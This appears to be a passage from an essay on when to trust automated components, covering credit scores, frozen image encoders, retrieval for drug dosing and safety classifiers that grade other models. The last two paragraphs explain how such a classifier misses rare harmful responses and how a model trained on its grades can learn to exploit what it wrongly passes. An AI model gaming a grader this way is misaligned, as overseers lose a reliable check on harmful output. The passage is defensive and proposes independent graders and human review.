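| Safety classifier that grades another model | Total if it is the only grader | Release of a harmful model | Yes, by reading the graded response | Yes, if it runs as an online service |

The credit score does badly on every factor, so accepting it without limits is hard to defend, and a lender should try to replace it. If a scorecard without it has an error rate one percentage point higher, the lender will make 100 more wrong decisions in 10,000 applications. The lender has to weigh those errors against being able to explain every refusal. If the loss of accuracy is much larger, the lender could keep the score but cap its influence, resubmit fixed test cases each month, and send an officer the files in which the score decides the outcome.

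A factory that sorts machine parts from photographs can reasonably accept a frozen encoder after testing the whole system on its own pictures. It should repeat the test when it changes the camera or the lighting. A hospital that uses the same encoder to detect eye disease has more reason to want a mapping from the encoder's output to the diagnosis that it can check. Keeping the encoder frozen won't protect patients from errors caused by a different scanner.

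Suppose a doctor asks an AI assistant for the right dose of a drug for a patient with kidney disease, and the assistant retrieves an article. The doctor can accept the retriever for finding articles but not for judging them, since its similarity scores don't measure truth. For a risky treatment, the doctor should read the passage and look for a second source based on different evidence. Two review articles that cite the same trial don't qualify because, in Hardwig's terms, both chains of appeals to authority end with the researchers who ran it. A second search by another method may find an article that the first one missed. The hospital should also save a dated copy of what the doctor read, in case the article is later corrected or withdrawn.

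Developers who use a classifier to grade another model's responses should limit its role. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of such a classifier when harmful responses are rare. If 1% of responses are harmful, a classifier that passes everything is 99% accurate. Vandenburgh describes the same problem in tests for rare diseases. The developers need to know what share of known harmful responses the classifier catches, and people should read a large random sample of the responses it passes.

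The risk grows if the developers also train the model on the classifier's grades. Training rewards any harmful response that the classifier wrongly passes, so the model's responses may drift away from the kind on which the classifier's track record is based. Developers can guard against this by keeping a second, differently built grader and a group of human readers whose judgements are never used in training.
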